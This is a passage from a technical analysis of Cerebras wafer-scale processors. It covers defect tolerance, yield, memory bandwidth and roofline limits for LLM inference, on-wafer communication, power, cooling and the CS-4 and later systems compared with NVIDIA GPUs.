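Slow cores could also explain the reserve. Under the patent, a core is defective if it can't run at an acceptable frequency, voltage or current, even if it calculates correctly. Slow cores could be far more common than dead ones. But according to Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale*, the faster WSE-3T has the same 900,000 active cores as the WSE-3, although its advertised arithmetic performance is twice as high. If slow cores were the main reason for the reserve, the faster version should have fewer active cores, unless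 Cerebras picks the best wafers for it or raises the voltage.

Clustered defects are probably a bigger part of the answer. A link that can bypass one dead core can't bypass five in a row. The patent's fallback for a solid patch of dead cores is to retire whole rows or columns, which uses up spares quickly. If even one field is beyond repair, all 84 have to be scrapped. Cerebras may also want a reserve for cores that fail in use, since its product page describes a "fail-in-place" design, in which the machine keeps running despite a failed part.

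Random defects therefore explain roughly a sixth of the unused cores. The rest are most likely a reserve for defect clusters, screw holes and later failures, but the evidence doesn't show how many cores each accounts for.

### How much working silicon does each wafer give?

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Cerebras's WSE-3 is a square that covers 65% of it, while 72 H100-sized dies would cover 83%. The patent also mentions a cross-shaped chip and a "pixelated circle" made from every field that fits on the wafer, either of which could use more of the silicon.

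The WSE-3 has about 42,900 mm² of working silicon, excluding its unused cores. An H100-sized die with 12 of its 144 blocks turned off has about 746 mm². Matching the WSE-3 therefore takes 58 such dies, or about 80% of the 72 on a GPU wafer. The GPU wafer provides more working silicon only if the manufacturer can sell more than about 80% of its dies after harvesting.

That depends on how much of the GPU has no backup. The table uses the harvested yields at 0.001 defects per mm² when half, a quarter or a tenth of the die has no backup.

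| | Share of dies sold | Working silicon per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| WSE-3 | every wafer usable | 42,900 mm² |
| GPU, half of die unrepairable | 67% | 36,000 mm² |
| GPU, a quarter unrepairable | 82% | 44,100 mm² |
| GPU, a tenth unrepairable | 92% | 49,400 mm² |

The 80% threshold assumes that Cerebras can use every wafer and that core blocks fill the whole GPU die. If the blocks fill only half of the die, switching off twelve of them disables less area, and the threshold falls to 76%. If instead Cerebras had to scrap one wafer in ten, the threshold would fall from 80% to 72%. The comparison also treats all working silicon as equally useful, though the two companies fill theirs very differently.

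So the wafer-scale design has no large advantage or disadvantage in how much working silicon it gets from a wafer. It avoids throwing away whole dies, but it loses about as much silicon around the edge of the wafer.

### Does Cerebras make custom masks?

Xie and colleagues describe a repair method very different from switches and registers. They write that each batch of wafers gets its own masks for the upper metal layers, with wiring that routes around the defective cores, and that these masks add materially to the cost. But their cost estimate refers to masking "for each wafer" rather than each batch.

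Masks made for a whole batch can't route around random defects, because those land in different places on every wafer. They could help only with faults that recur throughout the batch. This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' reason for working in batches, which is that wafers vary less within a batch than between batches.

Masks made for a single wafer could in principle deal with random defects, but this would bring back the discretionary wiring of the early attempts. TSMC would have to interrupt production, test the half-finished wafer, and make masks that it would use only once. Also, because one mask prints all 84 fields, a detour around one dead core would appear in the same place in every field unless TSMC swapped masks partway through a layer. Xie and colleagues call such a swap unfeasible when they explain why Cerebras can't put special circuits in the outer fields.

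Cerebras's documents support the electronic method. The patent describes setting the repair in registers after the wafer is finished. Its first filing was in 2018, so the design could have changed since. But in the January 2025 comparison, Cerebras still describes a system that detects a defect and reconfigures the connections around it, and doesn't mention custom masks.

Cerebras therefore probably doesn't use new masks for each wafer, but it could use new ones for each batch, perhaps to correct for differences between batches. The registers would then handle individual defects. SemiAnalysis has good industry contacts and may know something Cerebras hasn't published, but its explanation of what the masks do can't be entirely right.

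### Where the cost falls

Cerebras seems to waste very few wafers. Cutress (2020), in *Cerebras’ Wafer Scale Engine Scores a Sale*, reported a yield of 100% for the first generation, and Xie and colleagues write that nearly 100% of the wafers from TSMC are good enough to go into a server. Cerebras, however, says that even fault-tolerant chips "will not yield close to 100%" in practice, since a cluster of defects can overwhelm the spares. The high figures also describe wafers as they arrive from TSMC, before Cerebras aligns each one precisely with a connector, a circuit board and a cold plate. A mistake in that step could ruin the whole wafer.

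Scrapping some wafers would still be cheap. Xie and colleagues put the price of a wafer at about $20,000, so discarding one in ten before assembly would add about $2,200 to the cost of each good one. The unused cores cost more, because the hardware around the wafer is built to support them too. The same analysts estimate that the parts of a CS-3 and its memory server cost $450,000. If the machine's output is proportional to its active cores, leaving 7% of them off wastes about $32,000 of hardware, more than the price of the wafer.

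The delays from a run of bad wafers could hurt Cerebras more than the cost of the silicon. The company warns in the *Risk Factors* section of its prospectus that it must substantially expand its manufacturing and could breach contracts if it doesn't. OpenAI can terminate part of its agreement if Cerebras delivers capacity late.

The small cores may reduce the chip's performance more than any other part of the method. The WSE-3 performs about 0.34 teraflops of dense 16-bit arithmetic per square millimetre. NVIDIA lists the H100, which is made on the same generation of TSMC processes, at about 990 teraflops, or 1.2 per square millimetre. Xie and colleagues think the small cores that Cerebras needs for harvesting probably explain the difference. Each core has its own router and control circuits, while a GPU shares such circuits among many more arithmetic units.

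Yield can't explain the whole gap, however. About half of the wafer is SRAM, which Cerebras put there for speed. The rest reaches 0.68 teraflops per square millimetre, still 44% below the H100's average over its entire die. If small cores are responsible for even a fifth of that shortfall, Cerebras loses more arithmetic throughput to them than to the 70,000 cores it leaves switched off.

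## Why does memory on the chip make each user's answer faster?

Half of Cerebras's wafer is memory, which leaves less room for arithmetic circuits. This slows decode very little, because producing a token for one user takes very few calculations for each byte the chip reads.

### The roofline

Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations a program performs per byte it reads from memory. A chip can't calculate faster than its arithmetic units allow, or faster than the numbers arrive, so

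attainable speed = the lesser of peak arithmetic and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Engineers call this rule the roofline because a graph of speed against intensity slopes upward and then goes flat. It flattens at the chip's balance point, which equals the peak arithmetic rate divided by memory bandwidth. Below that intensity, a program gains speed from faster memory but not from extra arithmetic units, and above it the reverse is true.

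When a chip decodes for one user at 16-bit precision, it does one multiplication and one addition with each two-byte weight, for an arithmetic intensity of 1 operation per byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a range of 1 to 2 for single-token decode. Less precise weights raise the intensity, to 4 at four bits.

Prefill uses each weight many times. When a 1,000-token prompt passes through one of the 8,192-by-8,192 matrices in Llama 3.1 70B, the chip performs about 134 billion calculations. It reads 134 MB of weights and moves another 33 MB of token data, so the intensity is about 800 calculations per byte.

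| Chip and precision | Dense arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Balance point, calculations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-3, 16-bit | 15.6 petaflops | 21,000 TB/s | 0.74 |
| H100, 16-bit | 0.99 petaflops | 3.35 TB/s | about 300 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 petaflops | 19.2 TB/s | about 210 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35 petaflops | 19.2 TB/s | about 1,800 |

At an intensity of 1, a Rubin GPU can use only 0.5% of its 16-bit arithmetic capacity, while the wafer can in theory use all of its own. The next table applies the roofline to one wafer and to 27 Rubin packages, which together have about as much silicon as the wafer.

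| Arithmetic intensity | 27 Rubin GPUs | WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (decode, one user) | 0.5 petaflops | 15.6 petaflops |
| 30 | 15.6 petaflops | 15.6 petaflops |
| 800 (prefill) | 108 petaflops | 15.6 petaflops |

The wafer is 30 times ahead for a single user, level at an intensity of 30, and seven times behind in prefill. These are upper limits that ignore all communication, but experiments show the same pattern. *WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the previous wafer, the WSE-2, with an NVIDIA A100 GPU from the same manufacturing generation. The wafer was 606 times as fast at multiplying a large matrix by a single list of numbers, the main operation in decode, but only about eight times as fast at multiplying two large matrices, the main operation in prefill.

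### What batching does for a GPU

Batching raises the arithmetic intensity of decode because the chip does more calculations with each weight it reads. But the chip has to read each user's KV cache separately, which limits how much batching can raise the intensity.

In the earlier example of Llama 3.1 70B with about 10,700 tokens per conversation, forty users bring the intensity to about 24. Adding more users can't raise it above 48, which is far below the balance point of an H100 or a Rubin. With the 96,300-token inputs typical of coding agents, the limit is about 12. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) finds the same effect in two much smaller models, where the balance points of two GPUs are 5 to 22 times the limit. Batching could have brought those models up to the balance point only with contexts shorter than about 200 tokens.

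Low use of a GPU's arithmetic units during decode is therefore normal. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives an example with 64 requests on an H20, an NVIDIA GPU with a balance point of 74. The intensity is about 11, so when the GPU uses 80% of its memory bandwidth, it uses 12% of its arithmetic capacity. Tuning the arithmetic would not raise the 12%.

### How many petaflops does the wafer really have?

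The wafer's balance point depends on its dense arithmetic speed, which Cerebras doesn't publish. The advertised 125 petaflops is a sparse figure, which includes multiplications by zero that the cores skip. Most language models have few weights that are exactly zero, so an operator serving one should expect close to the dense speed.

The 15.6 petaflops in the tables come from Xie and colleagues, who assume that the sparse figure is eight times the dense one. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* uses a ratio of ten to one for the newer WSE-3T, with 25 dense petaflops against an advertised 250. At that ratio, the WSE-3 would have 12.5 dense petaflops.

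The wafer's peak compute rate may be higher. According to Lie, each core can work on eight 16-bit numbers at once. If each core does eight multiplications and eight additions per clock cycle, 900,000 cores at the roughly 1.4 GHz that The Next Web reports for the WSE-3 would reach about 20 petaflops. The balance point would then be 0.96, compared with 0.74, or 0.6 with the ten-to-one ratio. All three are below the intensity of single-user decode, so the wafer has enough memory bandwidth for it whichever figure is right.

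The wafer's 21 PB/s of memory bandwidth is the sum over 900,000 memories, each next to its own core. Each memory delivers only about 23 GB/s, less than the DRAM in a laptop. That is about 17 bytes per clock cycle, enough to supply the eight 16-bit weights the core can multiply each cycle.

### How fast could one user's answer be?

Eight H100s have a combined memory bandwidth of 26.8 TB/s, so they can read the 140 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 70B at most about 190 times a second. Each read normally produces one token per user, so one user can get at most about 190 tokens per second unless speculative decoding produces several tokens per read.

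The four wafers that hold the same model have a combined bandwidth of 84 PB/s, enough to read its 140 GB of weights 600,000 times per second, but no single user can get close to that speed. Lie explains that Cerebras gives each layer its own region of a wafer and stores the layer's weights and KV cache there. A token passes through the regions in turn, and the last region's output goes back to the first to produce the next token. While one region works on a user's token, the other 79 can work only on other users' tokens.

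Based on the published specifications, one user can get an estimated maximum of about 6,000 tokens per second. Each core can read its entire 48 KB of memory in about 2 microseconds. All the cores in a region read at the same time, so a region of any size also takes about 2 microseconds. Each token requires reading eighty regions in a row, which takes about 170 microseconds.

The speed of arithmetic sets a similar limit. Each layer has about 875 million weights and needs 1.75 billion calculations per token. With 20 layers on each wafer, each layer's region has a twentieth of the wafer's 15.6 petaflops, so its calculations take 2.2 microseconds per token. Over 80 layers, that limits the speed to about 5,600 tokens per second. Neither figure includes time for communication.

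The four wafers have about 3,000 times the memory bandwidth of the eight H100s, but their maximum speed for a single user is only about 30 times as high. They also contain 28 times as much silicon.

A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs is a fairer comparison because it has about two thirds as much silicon as the four wafers. Its combined bandwidth is about 1,380 TB/s, enough to read the weights nearly 10,000 times a second. Based on bandwidth alone, the rack could answer one person faster than the wafers could. To do so, however, all 72 GPUs would have to work on every layer together and exchange results between steps. On the wafer, a layer's weights and all the arithmetic units that use them fit in a square about 5 cm across.

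The number of layers matters as much as the number of weights. A model with half as many layers, each twice as large, would fit on the same four wafers but have about twice the ceiling on each user's speed, because each token would pass through only 40 regions. WaferLLM notes that today's models have fairly narrow layers because they were designed with GPUs in mind, and it expects wider layers to suit wafers better.

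A mixture-of-experts model makes the calculation less certain. A GPU can use its full memory bandwidth to read only the "experts", or blocks of weights, that a token needs. On a wafer, the benefit of reading fewer weights depends on where the experts are stored. If each expert has its own group of cores, the groups holding unused experts sit idle, and the groups in use still need up to 2 microseconds to read their memory. Spreading every expert across the whole region would use more of its bandwidth, but the results would have to travel further.

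All of this assumes that the weights are already on the wafer. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for estimating the performance of AI systems, also models streaming them in from outside, as Cerebras did for training. It estimates that for one user of a 180-billion-parameter model, five H100s need at least 21.5 milliseconds per token, while the wafer needs 300. The wafer's figure is probably too low, because it is based on weights arriving at 1.2 terabytes per second, and the WSE-3's external link carries 1.2 terabits per second, an eighth as much. At that rate each token would take 2.4 seconds.

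### Adding up results across the mesh

When Cerebras opened its service in 2024, it ran Llama 3.1 70B at 450 tokens per second, or 2.2 milliseconds per token. By the estimate above, reading the weights should take less than a tenth of that time. Much of the rest probably goes into moving results between cores and waiting for them to arrive.

A core can't read another core's memory directly, so data travels in messages from core to neighbouring core, at about one clock cycle per step. *MeshRT* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the WSE-3's grid as 762 by 1,172 cores. At 1.4 GHz, a message takes about 0.8 microseconds to cross the grid's longer side. Crossing one of the 5 cm regions, about 210 cores wide, takes 0.15 microseconds. A layer needs several such crossings, and six would add about 0.9 microseconds to the 2 microseconds of reading.

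The crossings come from how the cores share the work. To multiply a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, the software cuts the matrix into tiles and gives one to each core. Each core multiplies its tile by the matching part of the list. This produces only partial sums, so the cores in a column have to add theirs together. The cores usually need the totals for the next step, so the totals have to be sent back to them. Engineers call the summing and sending back together an allreduce.

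In Cerebras's demonstration code, the first core in a line sends its partial sum to the second, which adds its own and sends the result to the third, and so on down the line. A line of 400 cores needs 399 additions, and each has to wait for the one before. Using more cores makes the multiplication faster but requires more of these additions.

WaferLLM uses a tree instead. Suppose it divides the 400 cores into 20 groups of 20. In all the groups at the same time, sums move from both ends towards a core in the middle, which takes about ten additions in a row. The 20 group totals then move towards the middle of the line in the same way, which takes about ten more. The longest chain is about 20 additions instead of 399. Messages still cover the distance, but most of the cores along the way only pass them on.

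With N cores and K levels of grouping, the longest chain grows in proportion to K × N^(1/K) rather than N. More levels can shorten it further, but each level needs another message route through the central core, and the routers support only a few, so WaferLLM uses two levels. On the WSE-2, its method multiplied a matrix by a list up to 4.6 times as fast as Cerebras's version.

WaferLLM also avoids rearranging results between multiplications. The results of one multiplication lie along one direction of the grid, but the next multiplication may need them along the other. Rearranging them would mean sending data from one corner of the grid to the opposite one, so WaferLLM stores the next matrix in a layout that accepts the results where they are.

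The KV cache causes another delay if the software always adds new keys and values at the end, because a single row of cores then has to store them all and do the related work while the other rows wait. WaferLLM shifts older entries to neighbouring rows so that every row holds about the same amount. This also makes room for a longer cache. On Llama 3 8B, the longest text the wafer could generate rose from 382 tokens to 137,548.

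Even so, communication took up much of the time. In the test where the WSE-2 was 606 times as fast as the A100, the matrix had 32,768 rows and columns and took up about 2.1 GB. The wafer finished in 2.03 microseconds, using about 5% of its rated bandwidth. He and colleagues had put the theoretical advantage at 7,000 times. They attribute the gap to long-distance communication, underused cores at the edges, and the cores' inability to fully overlap memory access with calculation. A matrix a quarter of the size took 1.2 microseconds, more than half as long, so much of the time seems to be a delay that hardly depends on the amount of data.

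Cerebras avoids spreading every layer over the whole wafer. Doing so would let all 900,000 cores read a layer together, but every sum would have to cross the full grid. In the WaferLLM tests, enlarging the grid from 420 by 420 cores to 660 by 660 made decoding on Llama 3 8B 17% slower, even though it used about two and a half times as many cores.

### Keeping the cores in step

The cores also have to coordinate their next step. The WSE-3 has no shared memory from which they could all read the current list of requests, for example when one user's answer has ended and another's can start. *MeshRT* (He et al.) lists how long the alternatives take. Sending one message to every core takes 100 to 1,000 clock cycles. Querying the host, the ordinary computer that controls the wafer, takes about 7,000 cycles, or 5 microseconds at 1.4 GHz, which is longer than reading two full layers. Exchanging messages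 between every pair of cores would take 100,000 cycles or more.

These delays add up because a single token can involve hundreds of such decisions. In the MeshRT measurements, leaving them to the host took 65% to 78% of each step's time. MeshRT works out in advance which cores each decision can affect, then attaches a few bytes of instructions to the data those cores already exchange. In the two models where the researchers could isolate the added time, it was 25 to 40 microseconds per token.

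### Exchanges between GPUs

GPUs also have to combine partial sums, but over longer distances. To read a model faster for one user, an operator can use tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across several GPUs. Each GPU reads only its share of the weights, so eight GPUs have eight times the bandwidth of one. But each produces only partial sums, which the GPUs usually have to combine twice per layer, or 160 times per token for Llama 3.1 70B. No GPU can start the next step until the totals arrive.

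Lie cites tests by the software company Databricks on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with one request at a time. Two H100s used 60% of their combined memory bandwidth, but eight used only 25%, so four times the hardware produced the answer only 1.7 times as fast. At 25%, eight H100s would read the model about 48 times a second, compared with the 190 that their memory allows. These are old results that a competitor picked, and newer software may do better. The speedup also contradicts Cerebras's claim, in the announcement of its service, that adding GPUs doesn't make individual answers any faster.

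Lie blames both the bandwidth and the delay of the links between GPUs, but bandwidth can hardly be the problem for a single user. Each exchange sends 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB, so all 160 exchanges add up to about 2.6 MB. An H100's links can move that in roughly 10 microseconds, while each token took about 21 milliseconds in the Databricks tests. Most of the loss must come from the delay in starting and completing each exchange, along with other software overhead.

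The delay matters more as the memory gets faster. Suppose each exchange in the rack of 72 Rubins took 5 microseconds. For each token, reading the weights would take 0.1 milliseconds and the exchanges would take 0.8 milliseconds, so one user would get about 1,100 tokens per second instead of nearly 10,000 without the delay. Doubling the HBM bandwidth would then raise the speed by only about 6%. To get much closer to the limit, NVIDIA would have to make the exchanges faster or overlap them with other work.

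Doubling the clock speed gave the WSE-3T a more even improvement. ServeTheHome lists 43.2 PB/s of memory bandwidth, up from 21, and the bandwidth of the network between cores has also doubled. Messages should therefore cross the wafer in about half the time, while the balance point stays roughly where it was. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, expect per-user speed to nearly double as a result.

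## What does using a whole wafer make harder?

The WSE-3T doubles the clock speed but still has 44 GB of memory on the wafer. A GPU maker can add memory by putting more or taller stacks beside its chip, but Cerebras has already filled the wafer. The wafer's size also makes it hard to move data on and off, to deliver tens of kilowatts to one piece of silicon, and to remove the resulting heat.

### Why does the wafer have so little external bandwidth?

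A CS-3 connects to other machines through 12 links of 100 gigabits per second each, or 150 GB/s in total. A single Blackwell GPU can send data six times as fast. The CS-3's cores can read all 44 GB of their memory in about 2 microseconds, but filling that memory from outside takes 0.3 seconds, roughly 150,000 times as long.

The wafer has about 86 cm of edge and moves data across it at 0.17 GB/s per millimetre. Xie and colleagues calculate that NVIDIA gets 130 times as much bandwidth per millimetre. They attribute the problem to the wafer's identical fields, not to an oversight by Cerebras.

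A fast external link needs a circuit called a SerDes, which turns the many slower signals inside a chip into a fast stream on a few wires. GPU designers place these circuits along the edge of the die. On the wafer, a circuit at the top of one field appears at the top of all 84. Only the 12 copies in the top row are along the wafer's edge, so the other 72 take up silicon but are unused.

Messages between cores also have to go around the useless copies. According to Xie and colleagues, each circuit takes up 1 to 3 mm² on a 5 nm process and needs empty space around it, because it interferes electrically with its neighbours. This leaves a hole in the mesh the size of 20 to 60 cores.

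A rough calculation suggests that Cerebras has room for some of this. Suppose each circuit carries 100 gigabits per second, and every field has four along its top and four along its bottom. Then 96 circuits would be at the edge of the wafer and carry a total of 9.6 terabits per second, eight times what the CS-3 has. All 672 circuits would cover between 1.5% and 4.4% of the wafer. That is a smaller share than the 7% of cores that Cerebras leaves switched off, so the holes in the mesh are probably a bigger deterrent than the lost silicon.

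Matching the bandwidth of GPUs would take up too much of the wafer. NVIDIA now lists 3 TB/s for each Rubin package, or 1.5 TB/s in each direction, so 27 packages, which contain as much silicon as one wafer, can send about 40 TB/s in total. To match that with the same circuits, the wafer would need over 22,000 of them, which would cover anywhere from half of its area to more than all of it. Faster circuits would reduce the number, but they would still leave too little room for a useful processor.

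### Does inference need more?

Cerebras told Xie and colleagues that serving language models doesn't require more external bandwidth. A rough calculation supports this for a model that Cerebras splits by layers. When Llama 3.1 70B runs on four wafers, each wafer passes on only the output of its last layer, which is 16 KB per token. The links can send that in 0.11 microseconds. The computation takes at least 2.2 microseconds per token, so the links are busy at most 5% of the time. Latency matters more than bandwidth, because even a tiny message takes about 5 microseconds to get from one CS-3 to the next.

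The claim is weaker when a KV cache has to move. The median coding request in Xie and colleagues' data would produce a 32 GB cache on Llama 3.1 70B, and sending that to a wafer would take 0.2 seconds even at full speed. Recent models have much smaller caches, but moving them still takes some time. The slow links also prevent Cerebras from splitting a single layer across wafers, as GPU operators routinely do across GPUs.

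Cerebras doesn't seem to believe the strong version of its claim. Three months later, it doubled the bandwidth in the CS-4 and wrote in the announcement that "more bandwidth and lower latency benefits both aggregated and disaggregated solutions" (Cerebras, 2026). A disaggregated system runs prefill and decode on separate machines, so it has to send the cache between them.

Cerebras prefers to compare the network inside its wafer with the links between NVIDIA's GPUs. Its *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) compares the 53.5 PB/s of the WSE-3T's mesh with 260 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth in a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, a ratio of more than 200. NVIDIA has since lowered Rubin's link speed, which reduces the rack's total to about 216 TB/s and increases the ratio. But the mesh figure is the combined bandwidth of the links between neighbouring cores, and a message that crosses the wafer uses hundreds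 of those links.

A more informative measure is how much data can pass from one half of each system to the other. The grid is 762 cores across at its narrowest, so a line through the middle of the wafer cuts 762 links. On the WSE-3T, these links together carry between 6 and 11 TB/s each way, depending on how Cerebras counts. At 1.5 TB/s per GPU, half of a Rubin rack can send about 54 TB/s to the other half. The rack has about 2.7 times as much silicon, but the wafer's bandwidth is no higher even after adjusting for that. The wafer's advantage is that short messages between nearby cores arrive very quickly, and Cerebras arranges models so that most messages are like this.

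### Why did the memory stop growing?

The first wafer had 18 GB of SRAM, the second had 40 GB and the third has 44 GB. The table combines the figures in AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* with those in ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026). The last row is the total divided by the number of cores.

| | WSE-1 | WSE-2 | WSE-3 |
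|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 16 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
| Transistors | 1.2 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Active cores | 400,000 | 850,000 | 900,000 |
| SRAM | 18 GB | 40 GB | 44 GB |
| SRAM per core | 45 KB | 47 KB | 49 KB |

Xie and colleagues attribute the small last step to SRAM itself. SRAM cells used to shrink with each new manufacturing process, as other circuits still do, but now they barely shrink. An SRAM cell works only if its transistors match closely, and random differences between transistors matter more as the transistors get smaller.

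That explains only part of the 10% increase. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell shrank from 0.027 square micrometres at 7 nm to 0.021 at 5 nm, so the area that held 40 GB on the WSE-2 could have held about 51 GB on the WSE-3. Cerebras instead kept the memory per core almost constant, as it had before, and used most of the new transistors for arithmetic. Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* puts the WSE-2 at 7.5 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, and the WSE-3 has roughly twice that.

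Cerebras will have fewer design choices from here on because newer manufacturing processes barely shrink SRAM. Xie and colleagues write that TSMC's common 3 nm process, N3E, doesn't shrink it at all compared with 5 nm, and TSMC's published cell area is 0.021 square micrometres for both. TSMC reported in December 2024 that its 2 nm process fits about 38 megabits of SRAM into a square millimetre, around 11% more than at 3 nm, so Xie and colleagues are slightly too pessimistic in expecting no improvement at 2 nm. Moving the same design to 2 nm would give Cerebras about 49 GB.

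Any further memory has to take area from the processor. About half of the wafer is SRAM. If Cerebras gave half of the remaining area to memory, the wafer would have 66 GB and half its present arithmetic capacity. Even a wafer with no processor would store only 88 GB, less than a third of the HBM in one Rubin package.

### Getting 25 kilowatts in

The WSE-3's total power is unusual, though its power density isn't extreme. Xie and colleagues put its power at 25 kW, or roughly 50 watts per square centimetre, and other estimates range from 23 to 27 kW. An H100 uses up to 700 watts and has a die of about 8 cm², which comes to 86 watts per square centimetre, although some of that power goes to the memory beside the die.

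The wafer runs at about 1 volt, so supplying 25 kW takes about 25,000 amperes. The heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. At 50 volts, the same power needs 500 amperes, and the same wire loses 1/2,500 as much heat. Engineers therefore deliver the power at a higher voltage and step it down just before the processor.

A whole wafer is harder to power than an ordinary chip because its centre is more than 10 cm from the nearest edge. On an ordinary GPU board, the converters sit beside the chip and the current travels a few centimetres across the board, which wouldn't work for the wafer. Cerebras instead feeds the power in from behind, through the circuit board, an approach called vertical power delivery. The CS-3 has 84 converters from the power-supply company Vicor, one behind each field, and each delivers about 300 amperes.

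The circuit board creates another problem because it expands more than silicon as it warms up. Silicon grows by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree, and a typical circuit board by about 15 millionths. If both warm up by 50 °C, a 21.5 cm wafer grows by 0.03 mm and the board behind it by 0.16 mm. Under a GPU die, the mismatch is only about 0.02 mm, which solder joints can survive. Xie and colleagues write that the mismatch across a whole wafer is large enough to crack a conventional package.

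Cerebras puts a flexible connector between the wafer and the board instead of soldering the wafer down. On the wafer's other side, it presses a polished copper cold plate against the silicon. The plate and the wafer can slide past each other while staying in contact. Cerebras had to develop the connector, the cold plate and the assembly tools itself.

### Getting 25 kilowatts out

Cerebras cools its wafer with water because the vapour chambers that cool chips in many servers don't work at that size. A vapour chamber is a flat sealed container in which liquid evaporates over the hot chip, condenses elsewhere and returns through a wick. In a chamber wide enough for the wafer, the wick can't return the liquid fast enough, so the hot spot dries out.

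A whole wafer is harder to cool because the water warms up as it crosses the cold plate. One of the problems Cerebras's founders list in the prospectus is cooling a chip this large "without the coolant getting warm before it reached the other side". The first system divided the cold plate into zones, each with its own supply of cool water, according to Tom's Hardware's *World's Largest Chip Gets a New Home*.

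The CS-3 also needs a high flow of cooling water. Xie and colleagues give a figure of about 100 litres per minute, or 4 litres per minute per kilowatt, compared with 1.5 per kilowatt in NVIDIA's reference design for a Blackwell rack. The water warms by about 3.6 °C as it passes through the CS-3, whereas at NVIDIA's rate it would warm by 9.6 °C. Most data centres would need larger pumps and pipes to install CS-3s.

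The water also has to be colder. It reaches the wafer at about 21 °C, while NVIDIA's rack accepts water of up to 45 °C. Outside air can cool water to 45 °C for much of the year, but cooling it to 21 °C usually requires refrigeration. Cerebras's site in Oklahoma has a chiller plant that can remove about 21 megawatts of heat.

Xie and colleagues attribute the cold water to the amount of heat per unit area, but that can't be the whole explanation if GPUs that produce more heat per unit area can be cooled with warmer water. Heat may pass less easily through a sliding contact than through a bonded one. Cerebras may also want a cool chip because lower temperatures make failures less likely, and a failure on the wafer puts much more silicon at risk. Tom's Hardware reported that the first wafer ran at half the temperature of a standard GPU.

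### What does the CS-4 change?

Cerebras announced the CS-4 on 18 August 2026 and planned to ship the first systems by the end of September. The figures come from that announcement, except for the memory capacity.

| | CS-3 | CS-4, per wafer | CS-4, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SRAM | 44 GB | 44 GB | 132 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 21.6 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s | 129.6 PB/s |
| Bandwidth between cores | 26.7 PB/s | 53.5 PB/s | 160.5 PB/s |
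| External bandwidth | 0.15 TB/s | 0.3 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Delay between wafers | 5 µs | as low as 2 µs | as low as 2 µs |
| Advertised arithmetic | 125 petaflops | 250 petaflops | 750 petaflops |

The Register concluded that the WSE-3T, which Cerebras calls a new processor, is the old one running at about 2.8 GHz instead of 1.4, according to The Next Web. The specifications fit that conclusion, since every figure that depends on the clock has doubled and the rest haven't changed.

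The extra speed comes from better power delivery. In the CS-4, the last power converters are about half a millimetre from the wafer, with no circuit board in between. Cerebras writes that this lets it supply nearly twice the power at almost the same voltage. A chip's power rises in proportion to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. Chips normally need a higher voltage to run faster, so their power grows faster than their speed. ServeTheHome finds it impressive that Cerebras seems to have avoided this. It suggests that the WSE-3 could always have run faster, and that Cerebras held it at 1.4 GHz because it couldn't supply the power or remove the heat.

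ServeTheHome guesses that each wafer now uses 54 kW, by doubling its figure for the WSE-3. A lower figure seems more likely, because Xie and colleagues' August analysis puts the whole rack at 125 to 135 kW, or at most 45 kW per wafer. At that power, the heat density is over 90 watts per square centimetre, slightly above the H100's. Even so, they had predicted in May that the CS-4 would need much less water per kilowatt, close to what GPU racks use.

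Cerebras also advertises up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3, a claim it bases on "internal benchmarking and projections" (Cerebras, 2026). The wafer can't account for that gain, because it does twice the work with nearly twice the power, and Xie and colleagues expect a slight improvement at best. Most of the gain would have to come from using the wafers differently, for instance by leaving prefill to other machines.

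New link modules on the top and bottom edges of the wafer carry twice as much data, and operators can replace them without changing the rest of the system. Cerebras can also connect wafers directly in a chain. A message takes about 3 microseconds through a network switch and 2 over a direct link, down from 5 in the CS-3. Xie and colleagues consider this a modest improvement, noting that competitors now quote switch delays in nanoseconds. They still don't expect Cerebras to split layers across wafers.

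### Are the 750 petaflops dense?

The CS-4's petaflop figures are for sparse 16-bit arithmetic, according to a footnote in StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4*. Cerebras's own announcement does not specify the type of arithmetic. At the sparse-to-dense ratios of ten or eight to one given earlier, the figures amount to 25 to 31 dense petaflops per wafer and 75 to 94 per rack.

This matters for Cerebras's claim on its product page that the WSE-3T has "56× more compute" than NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU. The claim implies 4.5 petaflops for the B300, which is NVIDIA's 16-bit figure when half of the numbers are zero. So Cerebras assumes that its chip skips at least seven of every eight multiplications and NVIDIA's skips one of every two. If neither chip skips any, the wafer has 11 to 14 times the B300's compute, from about 29 times the silicon. If the GPU uses 4-bit numbers, the compute ratio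 drops to about two.

### CS-5

Cerebras plans to release the CS-5 in 2027, with a new wafer in the same rack design. It is aiming for up to 10,000 tokens per second per user on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and up to 5,000 on the largest models. For the CS-4, it reports more than 4,400 on gpt-oss-120b.

Cerebras's August presentation doesn't give the new wafer's memory capacity or manufacturing process. At 3 nm, the SRAM figures above imply that capacity would stay near 44 GB unless Cerebras gave up some arithmetic hardware. The external links could change more. On 1 December, NVIDIA announced a partnership with Cerebras to explore NVLink Fusion, a version of NVIDIA's link for other companies' chips. NVLink would make it easier to connect wafers to GPUs, but it wouldn't by itself get more data across the wafer's edge.

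### Stacking DRAM on the wafer

The CS-6 is supposed to solve the memory problem by stacking DRAM on top of the wafer. Cerebras says it began work on this in 2024, but it hasn't announced a date. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) points out that chipmakers will keep using 300 mm wafers for the foreseeable future, so Cerebras can only expand upward.

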